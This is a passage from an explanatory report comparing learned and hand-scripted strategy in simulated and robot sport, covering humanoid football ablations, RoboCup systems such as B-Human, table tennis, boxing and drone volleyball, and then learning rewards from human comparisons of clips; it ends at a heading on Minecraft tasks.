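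If at least one teammate is near the ball for 40 per cent of a match and both are near it for 6 per cent, the score is 1 − 0.06/0.40 = 0.85. In the experiment, the score fell during the first day, then rose above 0.85 by the end of training. Typically, one player went for the ball while the other moved upfield.

The score alone doesn't show that the second player was doing anything useful. A player lying on the ground far from the ball would raise the score as much as one running into space. This may be why it started high, before the players could run.

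Passing gives more direct evidence. The researchers counted a pass when the ball travelled at least 5 metres between one teammate's touch and the other's. By the end of training, 6 per cent of touches were passes, and about 40 per cent of those passes travelled more than 10 metres, up from less than 20 per cent after one day. The 6 per cent is hard to compare with human football because dribbling involves many touches. The definition also includes lucky deflections, but luck is unlikely to explain why passes became longer and more frequent.

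The researchers also borrowed a measure from the analysis of human football called off-ball scoring opportunity. It estimates the chance that a player without the ball will soon score from a given place, by combining the chances that the ball will go there, that the player will control it and that the player will score from there. This measure rose substantially during training, although the players received no reward for passing or positioning themselves well.

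Some of that rise may have come from better shooting, because the researchers refitted the model to the players' own results at each stage of training. If players became twice as likely to score from a given place, a teammate standing there would receive twice the score without moving. The measure therefore supports the claim that positioning improved, but it doesn't separate positioning from the players' other skills.

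Another test measured how strongly players responded to the ball, their teammate and their opponents. The researchers moved one of these to a random place and used KL divergence to measure how much a player's action probabilities changed. The technique comes from *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), an earlier study of two-against-two football with much simpler bodies. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, it had less than 5 times as much effect as moving the teammate and about 10 times as much as moving an opponent. The players had become much more responsive to one another, although the test didn't measure whether they responded well.

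Liu and colleagues also examined the network's memory. They trained simple classifiers to work out the same facts about the match from either this memory or the player's raw observations. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The classifiers could tell whether the teammate was the player closest to the ball with 84 per cent accuracy from the memory and 62 per cent from the observations. For whether an opponent had fallen, accuracy was 68 per cent from the memory and 85 per cent from the observations. The network had apparently made some facts about teamwork easier to use and discarded others. The test shows which information was available, but not whether the player acted on it.

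The drill priors also still influenced play. Across an hour of matches, the players' behaviour was closest to the prior for following a target. As they prepared to kick, their behaviour shifted from that prior towards the three priors for handling the ball, then returned to its usual pattern.

### Did the players mean to pass?

A teammate may happen to be where the ball goes, so the researchers designed a five-second probe task. The passer started deep in its own half with the ball nearby. Its teammate started near the halfway line, on the left or right wing with equal probability. Two defenders, drawn from the 13 evaluation opponents, started in the centre, which should have made a kick towards the teammate's wing a good choice.

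An attempt scored 1 if the passer kicked the ball forwards and towards the teammate's side of the pitch, and 0 if it kicked forwards and towards the other side. An attempt scored 0.5 if a defender reached the ball first or the passer's first kick went backwards. A passer that ignored its teammate would therefore average 0.5.

Early in training the average fell below 0.5, perhaps because the players were avoiding each other. By the end it had reached 0.6, which Liu and colleagues describe as kicking to the receiver's wing 60 per cent of the time.

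The automatic scores of 0.5 complicate that description. If a share *f* of attempts received them, and the passer chose the teammate's side in a share *q* of the others, the average score is

0.5f + (1 − f)q

Setting this equal to 0.6 gives q = 0.5 + 0.1/(1 − f). If no attempts received the automatic score, the passer chose the teammate's side 60 per cent of the time. If half of them did, it chose that side in 70 per cent of the rest, which is 35 per cent of all attempts. Liu and colleagues report only the average, so either case is possible.

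The test also records only the ball's sideways direction, so a passer that dribbled up the teammate's wing could score as well as one that passed accurately. The result is evidence that the teammate's position influenced the passer, but 10 points above chance is a modest effect in a situation designed to favour passing.

The researchers also tested whether the players' value functions, which estimate future reward, predicted more reward from goals when the ball was travelling towards the receiver's wing. For both passer and receiver, the correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours but reached 0.2 to 0.4 by the end. The players had learned that moving the ball towards a teammate tends to help, but correlations of this size account for only 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

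### Removing parts of the method

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or changing parts of their training method to find out what each contributed. They compared four versions, training three populations of 16 players with each. All four versions used the same movement controller, and those with drill priors used the same three sets of priors.

| Version | Drill priors | Dense rewards | Result |
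|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Running to the ball, moving it towards goal | Highest ratings, similar in all three runs |
| Goal rewards only | Yes | None | Scored goals, but moved slowly and couldn't get up after falls |
| No drill priors | No | Same as standard | Rolled along the floor in two runs, handled the ball in the third |
| Teamwork rewards | Yes | Standard rewards plus two for teamwork | Played reasonably well, but generally worse than standard |

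The drill priors made some learning possible from sparse goal rewards alone, but players trained this way did not move well. A likely reason is that getting up off the ground earns nothing immediately when only goals are rewarded. In the standard version, a player that gets up can start earning reward for running almost at once.

Without drill priors, the players in the third run did learn to run, but they moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. Handball is legal in this simulation, and this poor technique worked well enough to earn some reward. Training never replaced it. The movement controller was built from human recordings, but it didn't stop players from rolling across the pitch. The recordings included some dives and slides, which may have made moving along the ground easier to discover.

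Each version had only three runs, but the difference between versions is large. If the drill priors had no effect and three of these six runs were going to fail anyway, the chance that all three failures would be in the group without priors is 1 in 20. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the standard players also had 17.5 billion steps of drill training. It seems unlikely that this much extra match practice would have stopped the rolling, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

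The teamwork rewards had a less intuitive effect. One encouraged players to kick the ball towards a teammate, and the other encouraged teammates to spread out and control more of the pitch. Players trained with them ran, got up and controlled the ball about as well as the standard players, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 per cent lower.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the rewards conflict, since a sideways kick can earn the passing reward without bringing the ball closer to goal. The second is that the outer loop had more to tune. In the standard version, it adjusted 13 numbers (a weight and a discount factor for each of four rewards, four mixture weights for the priors, and the overall strength of the penalty), plus settings such as the learning rate. Two more rewards added four numbers, and a population of 16 may be too small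 to search so many combinations.

The two teamwork rewards tested in this experiment didn't help under its training method, but better-designed rewards or a larger population might have produced a different result. The researchers suggest trying behaviour priors for cooperative play.

Across all four versions, players that passed more often and over longer distances tended to have higher Elo ratings. This doesn't show that passing caused the better results, because poor movement, such as rolling along the floor, makes a player bad at both passing and winning.

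### What other experiments add

Every version in the ablation used motion capture, self-play and population-based training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Related experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained real robots to play one-against-one football. Several of them had also worked on the humanoid study. The robots were 51 centimetres tall with 20 joints, and they learned in simulation without recordings of human movement. The researchers first trained one policy to get up and another to score against an untrained opponent, then combined the two and continued training through self-play.

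When the researchers left out this separate training, the players either rolled on the ground or stood upright without learning to score, depending on the set-up. This closely resembles the failure without drill priors, despite the different body and training method, and strengthens the case for teaching some skills before the full game. The robot study also suggests that motion capture isn't always necessary, at least for a simpler body, although the researchers designed key poses by hand to teach the robot to get up.

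Haarnoja and colleagues also tried two-against-two football in a preliminary experiment. A player learned to stay away from the ball when its teammate was closer, but the players were less agile than in the one-against-one game.

DeepMind notes that in the earlier study with simple bodies, coordination had already emerged from teams competing with each other. Human recordings and ball drills therefore don't seem necessary for teamwork. In the humanoid study, they probably helped mainly by producing players that could move well enough for teamwork to matter.

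In *SMPLOlympics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained humanoids to play football using a movement prior, a few simple rewards and basic self-play, but no drills. They say their two-against-two results fell short of those from the "much more complex systems" in Liu and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence that the drills help, because Luo and colleagues used only about a billion samples and called their reward design rudimentary.

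In the penalty-kick experiment, players that used a latent movement prior succeeded 77 per cent of the time over 1,000 trials. Players trained without human data never succeeded, and neither did players given an adversarial style reward instead of the prior. Adding the style reward to the prior reduced success to 28 per cent. The recordings used for the style reward also showed running and dribbling, which were easier to imitate than kicking. Designers who use a style reward therefore have to choose the recordings carefully for each task.

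### How much the designers still had to specify

Liu and colleagues say that the prior knowledge their method needs "did not prove particularly onerous". This was far less knowledge than a script for 56 joints would require. Even so, they chose football recordings, invented four drills with ten reward terms between them, added four reward terms for matches and decided what each drill prior could observe. The players learned how to combine their skills by playing matches, but the designers had already chosen which skills they would practise.

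The designers also simplified the game. They used two players a side, mainly to save computation, so a player with the ball never had to choose between several teammates. There were no fouls, throw-ins or dedicated goalkeepers, and the players didn't tire. The players received measured positions instead of camera images, which Liu and colleagues think discouraged behaviour such as running backwards or hanging back. Liu and colleagues don't report how the players performed with an unfamiliar teammate, who might not share their conventions.

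The researchers couldn't compare their players with people, because people have no practical way to control the 56 joints. They say their method isn't suitable for training directly on real robots and that its results wouldn't transfer directly from simulation. More recent work has brought the individual skills to real robots, but Shao and colleagues train their SoccerBot policy with only the rewards for the commanded skill active, so it never has to learn whether to dribble or kick.

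Liu and colleagues expect the same principles to work in other team sports, but they tested only football. A new sport would at least need its own drills and rewards. Luo and colleagues tried team basketball with rewards similar to those they used for football, but got no interesting behaviour because picking up a ball is much harder than kicking one.

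## Scripted and learned strategy in robot sport

Liu and colleagues trained their simulated footballers to decide when to pass and where to run, because no one could finish a script that covered every situation in a match. B-Human, a team from Bremen, makes the same decisions with hand-written rules, and in 2026 it won every competitive match in its humanoid robot football division. So people can script a winning strategy, at least against the teams B-Human played. It is harder to find out whether a learned strategy would beat the script if both controlled equally capable players.

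### Layered learning in early RoboCup

Early RoboCup researchers had practical reasons to mix scripts with learning. Stone and Veloso (1998), in *Towards Collaborative and Adversarial Learning*, describe a simulated player that had to run up and shoot a moving ball. They first wrote a rule that started the run when the ball came within a fixed distance of the point where the two paths would cross. The player scored consistently from the position they had tuned the rule for, but on only 60.8 per cent of attempts from random positions around it. They then trained a neural network to decide when to start the run.

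Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Layered Learning*, turned this approach into a general method. People divide the task into layers and decide what each layer observes, what it can output and which learning algorithm it uses. Each finished layer then helps to train the next, by producing its training examples, supplying its inputs or removing some of its options. Their simulated footballers had three learned layers:

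1. **Intercepting the ball.** A defender turned at random while a forward shot at goal, and recorded which turns stopped the ball. A network trained on about 750 examples stopped 91 per cent of shots on target, about as many as a hand-calculated method.
2. **Judging a pass.** A passer kicked towards teammates and opponents who all used the learned interception skill. A decision tree learned to predict from 174 features, mostly about the players' positions, whether a pass would arrive. Passes to a random teammate succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and passes to the tree's choice 65 per cent.
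3. **Choosing a pass.** During matches, reinforcement learning chose between shooting and passing to each teammate. Its inputs were the player's area of the pitch and the tree's predictions, and it could choose only passes that the tree expected to succeed.

A team using the last layer outscored an otherwise identical team that passed at random, though random passing is a weak baseline. Stone and Veloso say one of the method's main limitations is that people must supply the layers.

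Attempts to do without hand-made layers went badly at the time. One group set out to evolve a complete team for RoboCup 1997 but ended up writing the basic skills by hand, and the team won two of its four games. A team that learned directly from its sensors was eliminated in the first round in 1998. By contrast, the team described in *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents* won the simulator competition in 1998 and 1999. Stone and Veloso present their competition results as "supporting evidence, rather than proof", and also credit their hand-built skills and team architecture. Because a match tests the whole team, its result can't show how much any one layer contributed.

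### How B-Human scripts a match

Stone and Veloso's team used learning for skills up to and including the choice of pass. B-Human's designers programmed pass selection by hand and used reinforcement learning only for walking, kicking and standing up. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which also uses a trained network to find the ball and other robots in camera images.

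Each robot starts by estimating where it, the ball and the other players are. From recordings and match videos, the team informally judged that a robot's error in its own position is typically below about 10 centimetres. Robots also send one another their positions, destinations and ball sightings. The league allows each team 12,000 messages per match, or about two per second for each of five players over 20 minutes.

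The top level is a strategy, which stays fixed for the match. It lists the available tactics, the conditions for switching between them, and set plays for kick-offs, free kicks and penalties. A tactic is a list of labelled places on the pitch. The tactic called 112, for example, has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. The conditions for switching are that the ball has been past a certain line for long enough or that the number of available players has changed. Each robot chooses a tactic and sends its vote to the others, and the majority wins.

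The robots then have to agree on who goes where. The goalkeeper is fixed, and each robot calculates the distances from the other players to the places in the tactic. It chooses the assignment in which the longest walk is as short as possible. If several assignments tie, it compares their second-longest walks, and so on. Suppose two players have these distances to cover:

| | Place X | Place Y |
|---|---|---|
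| Player A | 1 m | 5 m |
| Player B | 4 m | 7 m |

Sending A to X and B to Y gives the shortest total distance, 8 metres, but B has to walk 7 of them. Sending A to Y and B to X takes 9 metres in total, but neither robot walks more than 5. B-Human's rule selects the second option, which gets both robots into place sooner.

Checking every assignment was fast enough for six players, but ten players have 3,628,800 possible assignments. The designers therefore replace the distances with powers of two in order of size, so that 1, 4, 5 and 7 metres become 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each number is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the assignment with the lowest total also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. In the example, the first option totals 1 + 8 = 9 and the second 4 + 2 = 6. A standard algorithm finds the lowest total about 7,000 times faster than checking every assignment.

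One player also plays the ball, usually the one that can get behind it soonest, and keeps its place in the tactic while doing so. In B-Human's system before 2022, a teammate moved over to fill the gap, which left the players closer together and made passing less useful. Because robots can disagree about where the ball is, the designers tuned the newer system to let two players sometimes chase it rather than risk having none do so.

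Each remaining player moves within a zone, the part of the pitch closer to its own position than to any other player's. A hand-made formula rates every spot in the zone. The defender's formula favours spots that are between the ball and its own goal or that mark dangerous opponents, and penalises spots in the path of a teammate's shot. The player shifts its target in small steps towards higher ratings, and starts walking only if the new spot is considerably better. If a robot is off the pitch, its neighbours' zones expand to cover the space.

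To choose a pass, the player with the ball gives each teammate except the goalkeeper a value:

chance that the pass arrives × chance that the receiver scores

Both estimates come from hand-written formulas. The chance that the pass arrives depends on, for example, how close opponents are to the ball's path, and the chance of a goal depends on the distance to the goal and the shooting angle. Suppose one teammate has an 80 per cent chance of receiving the ball and a 30 per cent chance of then scoring, while another has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and a 60 per cent chance of then scoring. The first pass has a 24 per cent chance of leading to a goal and the second has a 30 per cent chance, so a player with a 25 per cent chance of scoring directly should pass to the second teammate.

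This formula avoids the credit problem that made OpenAI Five's designers adjust team spirit, because it counts a teammate's goal the same as the player's own. But it covers only one pass ahead, so a pass back to an unmarked defender is worth almost nothing, even if it would start a better attack.

Nearly every step also includes a bonus for keeping the previous choice of place, ball player, target position or pass. Without these bonuses, small changes in the estimates could make the robots switch back and forth.

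B-Human won all 24 of its Middle Division matches across four competitions in 2026, scoring 283 goals and conceding 12. The closest match ended 6–2. These matches had three or five players a side. At RoboCup, the team also played a demonstration match against HTWK Robots from Leipzig. Smith (2026) reports in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* that this was the first match between full teams of 11 humanoids. Because it was a demonstration, it is better evidence that the script can run with 11 players than that it plays well with them.

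It isn't clear how much of B-Human's success came from its strategy. Hasselbring and colleagues credit both the team-play software, developed over years on smaller robots, and the newly learned walking and kicking. The robots could walk at up to 2 metres per second and compete for the ball anywhere on the pitch. A team with that walk and a mediocre strategy might also have won most of its matches. The opponents also differed in vision, movement and software, so the results aren't a controlled comparison of scripted and learned strategy.

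### How the large-division champions make decisions

Tsinghua Hephaestus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the 2026 competition for larger robots against 21 other teams. Tsinghua University (2026) gives the team's knockout scores as 9–1, 8–0, 5–0 and 6–2. The team also won the adult-size title in 2025.

The team's robots rely more on learning than B-Human's do when they play the ball. ByteDance Seed, a research group that worked with the team, describes a kicking policy trained end to end, which means that all the steps from camera input to movement are trained together. The group also says training connects individual actions with competition tactics.

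Tsinghua Hephaestus' *Software Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the team's robots learned to walk, kick and get up by reinforcement learning, but a behaviour tree organises what they do. A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that the program runs through repeatedly. For example, it might make a robot search if it has lost track of the ball and otherwise check whether a teammate is closer to the ball. The team defines the tree in text files. The robots broadcast their own positions and the ball's, so each robot's tree can take its teammates into account.

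*Tsinghua Hephaestus 2026 Team Description Paper* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists "weak collaboration among multiple robots" among the limitations of the 2025 system. The team planned to add learned coordination and had begun experiments. Both documents predate the tournament, so the team may have added some learned coordination by July, but neither contains evidence that it won the title.

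*A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used by the 2024 adult-size champion. The later champions' own documents describe a large change in how robots move and kick, but much less change in how they work as a team.

Teams' hardware is becoming more similar. In 2026, 38 teams used robots from the same manufacturer, up from five the year before, according to 刘 and 魏 (2026), in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. This makes matches a somewhat better test of software, although teams can still train the same robot to walk in very different ways.

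### What learned strategies have achieved

In the one-against-one football study by Haarnoja and colleagues, a single policy learned both movement and tactics. The researchers compared its movements with scripts available for the same small robot, after tuning the scripts for walking and turning:

| On the real robot | Script | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
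| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Kicking speed, standing by the ball | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Kicking speed, with a run-up | Not tested | 2.77 m/s |

These are strong results for learned movement, which B-Human and Tsinghua also use. No scripted player took part in a match, so the results don't show how learned strategy compares with scripted strategy.

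Separate tests did find tactical behaviour. In all ten trials where an opponent had the ball, the robot first moved between the ball and its own goal. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. Some RoboCup teams script this defensive move by hand, but here the robot learned it. The robot also adjusted its steps in a way a programmer might not think to script, taking about 30 short steps to approach an opponent with the ball, compared with 20 longer ones when the opponent was away from it.

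The policy was trained in simulation and ran on the real robot without further training. During training, the researchers varied the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the delay in its observations, and gave the robot random pushes. Policies trained without this variation fell after every step or two on the real robot. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, cameras around the pitch supplied the positions of the players and ball, while RoboCup robots have to determine these themselves.

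Boxing gives some evidence about how to learn a strategy once the body can move. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained simulated humanoids with 29 joints. Their strategy policy chooses 32 numbers, and a decoder trained on about 30 minutes of professional boxers' movements, including mirrored copies, turns them into joint commands. This is the same kind of latent motion prior used in humanoid football. The policy first practised against an opponent that stood still, then trained by neural fictitious self-play. Its win rates against other versions included:

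| Opponent | RoboStriker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained against a random choice of past opponents | 69% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 76% |
| No practice against a standing opponent | 99% |
| Direct joint control with a style reward | 93% |
| Direct joint control | 100% |

A bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, so the wins over direct joint control may reflect better balance as much as better boxing. The wins over the first two opponents in the table are better evidence of strategy, because those opponents also learned through latent actions. The researchers ran the policies on two real robots, again with motion capture, and reported stable boxing but no win rates. They didn't test a hand-written boxer either.

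Table tennis has provided a more direct comparison. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a humanoid to return the ball to a chosen landing point. In simulation, 99.2 per cent of its returns were legal, and the average landing error was 15 centimetres. The robot then improved these strokes by rallying against a copy of itself, with landing points chosen without regard to the opponent. The rallies helped more than the same amount of extra practice with prescribed balls.

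The researchers then froze everything that controlled movement and trained a separate policy to choose one of nine landing regions before each stroke. The policy received the ball's recent positions, both players' positions and its own previous target. It earned +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, with small rewards for legal and accurate returns. It received no specific reward for aiming at corners or making the opponent run.

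To test the strategy, Dong and colleagues played it against three hand-written rules, with the same movement system on both sides. Each comparison used 1,600 simulated points:

| Rule for choosing the landing region | Points won by the learned strategy |
|---|---|
| Always the centre | 88.9% |
| Random | 81.9% |
| Farthest from the opponent | 73.1% |

Both sides could make the same strokes, so the advantage came from choosing better targets. This advantage is large, since a player that wins 73.1 per cent of points would win about 99 per cent of games to 11 if each point were independent.

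The scripts were very simple, though. The best one used only the opponent's current position. The learned strategy also used its own previous target and tended to aim for the opposite side next, which a coach could easily write as a rule. The learned strategy beat all three scripts, but it was not tested against one that an experienced player had refined for months. On the real table, the robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, but nobody tried the scripted rules against that player.

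The nearest comparison for a team game is volleyball between teams of three drones. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained individual skills first, then a team strategy that used those skills without changing them, and finally both together. The resulting teams won an average of 82.9 per cent of matches against other systems, some of which learned without a hierarchy and some of which chose skills using hand-written rules. Players also learned to switch roles and move in formation. The win rate is evidence that a learned team strategy can beat a scripted one, but it doesn't show the margin over the rule-based systems alone, and it depends on how good their rules were.

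### Fixed interfaces and end-to-end learning

All these systems except Haarnoja and colleagues' final policy have an interface, the information that the strategy level passes to the movement level. It may be a place on the pitch, a landing region or a set of latent numbers. In end-to-end learning, designers train everything from observation to action together, without specifying what passes between the levels.

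A fixed interface lets designers test and repair each level separately. Before training any strategy, Dong and colleagues could measure how accurately their robot hit a target. B-Human's designers can move the line at which the team changes tactic without retraining anything. When B-Human switched to robots about twice as tall, it kept most of the software for tracking players and the ball, changed a few settings, and replaced the movement skills.

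Correcting an end-to-end policy is less direct, because no single setting determines when it defends. The designer has to change the rewards, opponents or training data, retrain the policy, and check that the robot can still do everything else.

A fixed interface limits strategy to what the interface can express. In table tennis, the strategy policy can't specify spin or a slower ball. The movement policy doesn't observe the opponent, so it can't disguise a stroke from a particular player. In football, an interface that specifies only where to walk would exclude the short defensive steps that Haarnoja and colleagues' robot learned, unless the designers also included step length.

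Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, describe the same trade-off in an earlier version of the boxing study. Unrestricted exploration makes robots fall, while "overly restrictive controllers collapse strategy learning". The later version tested this by changing how many numbers the strategy policy could send:

| Numbers sent | Error in copying recorded movement | Win rate against the 32-number version |
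|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 mm | 7% |
| 16 | 86 mm | 24% |
| 32 | 39 mm | – |
| 64 | 35 mm | 39% |

With 8 numbers, the decoder couldn't reproduce the recorded boxing well, so the strategy had fewer useful movements to choose from. Going from 32 to 64 numbers made the movements slightly more accurate but the boxing worse, which Yin and colleagues attribute to slower learning in the larger space.

Designers can also use an interface for only part of the training. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) distinguishes sequential layered learning, which freezes a lower layer before training the next, from concurrent layered learning, which keeps refining the lower layer while the upper one learns. The table-tennis system is sequential, while the drone teams' final stage is closer to concurrent learning. Drone teams trained with that stage won 71.5 per cent of matches against a version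 trained without it. A strategy may need a movement that was unimportant during separate practice, and joint training lets the lower level improve it.

Haarnoja and colleagues loosened the structure in another way, by first penalising their football policy for departing from two separately trained skills, then reducing the penalty to zero once the policy's expected return passed a set threshold. The skills therefore helped early training without limiting the robot's final behaviour. Skild AI's football policy likewise has no published division between tactics and movement.

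Joint training makes the result harder to interpret. If a drone team improves when both levels change, the win rate alone can't show whether it chose better shots or hit them better. If a designer later replaces the strategy, the movement level may also still be adapted to the old one. For a team with only a few months to prepare a new robot, as B-Human had, these are good reasons to keep the levels separate, even if joint training might eventually produce stronger play.

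### When a script is good enough

Scripts depend heavily on accurate estimates of the match state. B-Human's robots agree on their positions because each calculates nearly the same distances. If their estimates of the ball differ, two may chase it, and if a robot misses an opponent, its passing formula overestimates the chance that a pass will succeed. Learned policies need good information too, and the robots in the football, boxing and table-tennis studies got much of theirs from external tracking systems. These studies therefore don't show that learned policies handle the uncertainty of a real RoboCup match better than scripts do.

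A script is also easier to write when there are few useful tactics. *B-Human 2017* calls the number of possible tactics with five robots per team "quite limited", since one keeps goal, leaving only four. Designers can watch matches, identify the common problems and add a rule for each. Teams of 11 allow many more combinations, and Hasselbring and colleagues list more sophisticated 11-a-side behaviour as future work.

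The results also depend on the strength of the opponents. All of B-Human's changes of tactic depend on the ball's position and the number of available players, so an opponent could learn where the boundary is and keep the ball just short of it. B-Human won every competitive match in 2026 by at least four goals, so these results are weak evidence of how it would cope with such an opponent. The large division was also uneven. UT Austin Villa, which finished fourth of 22, won one seeding match 9–0 and drew another 1–1.

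A fair test of learned against scripted strategy in robot football would give both sides the same robots, vision, movement skills and communication, and vary only how they make team decisions. The script should come from an experienced team such as B-Human, which should get as much time to tune it as the other side gets to train its policy. Both strategies should then face opponents that neither has met, including some trained to beat them. If the learned strategy still won more often, the advantage could not be due to a faster walk or a weak script.

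If the learned side's true win rate were 60 per cent, such a test would need about 200 matches without draws to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that rate from an even contest at the usual 5 per cent significance level. B-Human played 24 competitive matches in 2026, so most of the comparison would have to be done in simulation, with a smaller series on real robots to check whether the same side still won more often.

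## Getting the objective from human judgement or language models

A long series of matches can show which of two strategies wins more often, but not which one produces the behaviour the designer wanted. People can often tell by watching, even if they can't define what they are looking for. They also don't have to demonstrate the behaviour, which would be hard for a body with 56 joints. Designers can therefore collect people's judgements and build a reward function from them.

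### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Training can take thousands of hours of play, so it is impractical for a person to score everything an agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's judgements and used its output as the reward, so people had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

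The person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good or say that they can't compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the reward network's output.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the person.
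3. The reward network trains on all the choices collected so far.

To learn from a choice, the network needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which works like the Elo formula for match results. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the network gives to the steps in each clip, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

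Suppose a person compares two clips of a simulated footballer receiving a pass. In clip A, the player controls the ball and turns towards goal. In clip B, the ball bounces off the player's shin and rolls further upfield. The network has so far learned to favour forward movement of the ball, so it gives A a total reward of 1 and B a total of 2. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27 per cent.

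The person picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that choice, −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces this loss by raising the reward for A's steps and lowering it for B's. If the totals become 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B, the predicted chance that the person picks A rises to 65 per cent and the loss falls to 0.44. Training also changes the network's rewards for similar situations, so the agent's next round of training favours controlling the ball.

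People make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. The predicted chance of any choice therefore can't fall below 5 per cent, which limits the loss from a single surprising answer to about 3.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, and it could land upright and repeat the flip. The researchers said it was unclear how to write a reward for such behaviour, but *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used a hand-coded backflip reward that it credits to the original backflip paper. The result is therefore good evidence that comparisons can replace a hand-written reward, but not that writing one was impossible.

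The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate. In the table-tennis video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

### Why the choices don't determine one reward

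Even unlimited comparisons between pairs of clips can leave several reward functions that fit equally well. If both clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. The extra reward makes no difference in a match of fixed length, because every policy gains the same amount. In a drill that ends when somebody scores, however, waiting could earn a policy more reward than shooting.

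Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of data. If people compare complete matches and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, even unlimited data can't distinguish two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Those rewards have the same best policies, so a designer who only wants a good policy for that game can use either.

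The ambiguity becomes a problem if people never make mistakes. Suppose they always prefer a goal to a corner and a corner to losing the ball. Rewards of 4, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 4, 3 and 0. As with the rankings in Abboud and Gal's method, two sets of rewards with the same order can still make different actions best when results depend on chance.

People's occasional mistakes can be used to estimate how much more one option is worth than another, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer a goal to a corner 95 per cent of the time if the goal's reward were 4 and the corner's were 1, but only 73 per cent of the time if the corner's were 3. This works only if people's mistakes follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real data ever fit such assumptions perfectly.

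Ambiguity can also matter when designers move a learned reward to a new environment. Comparisons give no information about events that can't happen in training. In a simulator where the ball bounces back off the touchline, nobody compares two throw-ins, so the learned reward for a throw-in is arbitrary.

Rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour can also explain it equally well in a simulator but give different results on a real pitch. Suppose a simulated shot against the post rebounds left or right equally often. A reward of 10 for left and 0 for right averages 5, and so does the reverse, so both explain the expert's decision to shoot. If the ball rebounds left 90 per cent of the time on a real pitch, the first reward averages 9 and the second averages 1.

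### Learning a driving style

These results assume unlimited data, while designers usually have a few hundred or a few thousand choices, some of them wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a simple check called the trajectory alignment coefficient. Leaving ties aside, it is

(agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

where an agreement means that the reward function ranks two sequences of behaviour as the person did. If a reward agrees with 12 of 15 choices, its coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

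The coefficient can help people who tune rewards by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

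The researchers then made a smooth version of the coefficient that could train a reward automatically, and used it to teach driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked recorded races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons, and learned two weights from them:

| Reward | Weight on overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | About 0 |
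| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

The aggressive drivers hit other cars and left the track more often than drivers trained on the standard reward, but they didn't finish significantly higher. The timid drivers had fewer collisions, attempted fewer overtakes and finished lower. Comparisons can therefore specify a driving style that race results don't determine. But the task was easier than learning a reward from scratch, because people had already defined reward terms for overtaking and collisions.

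### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

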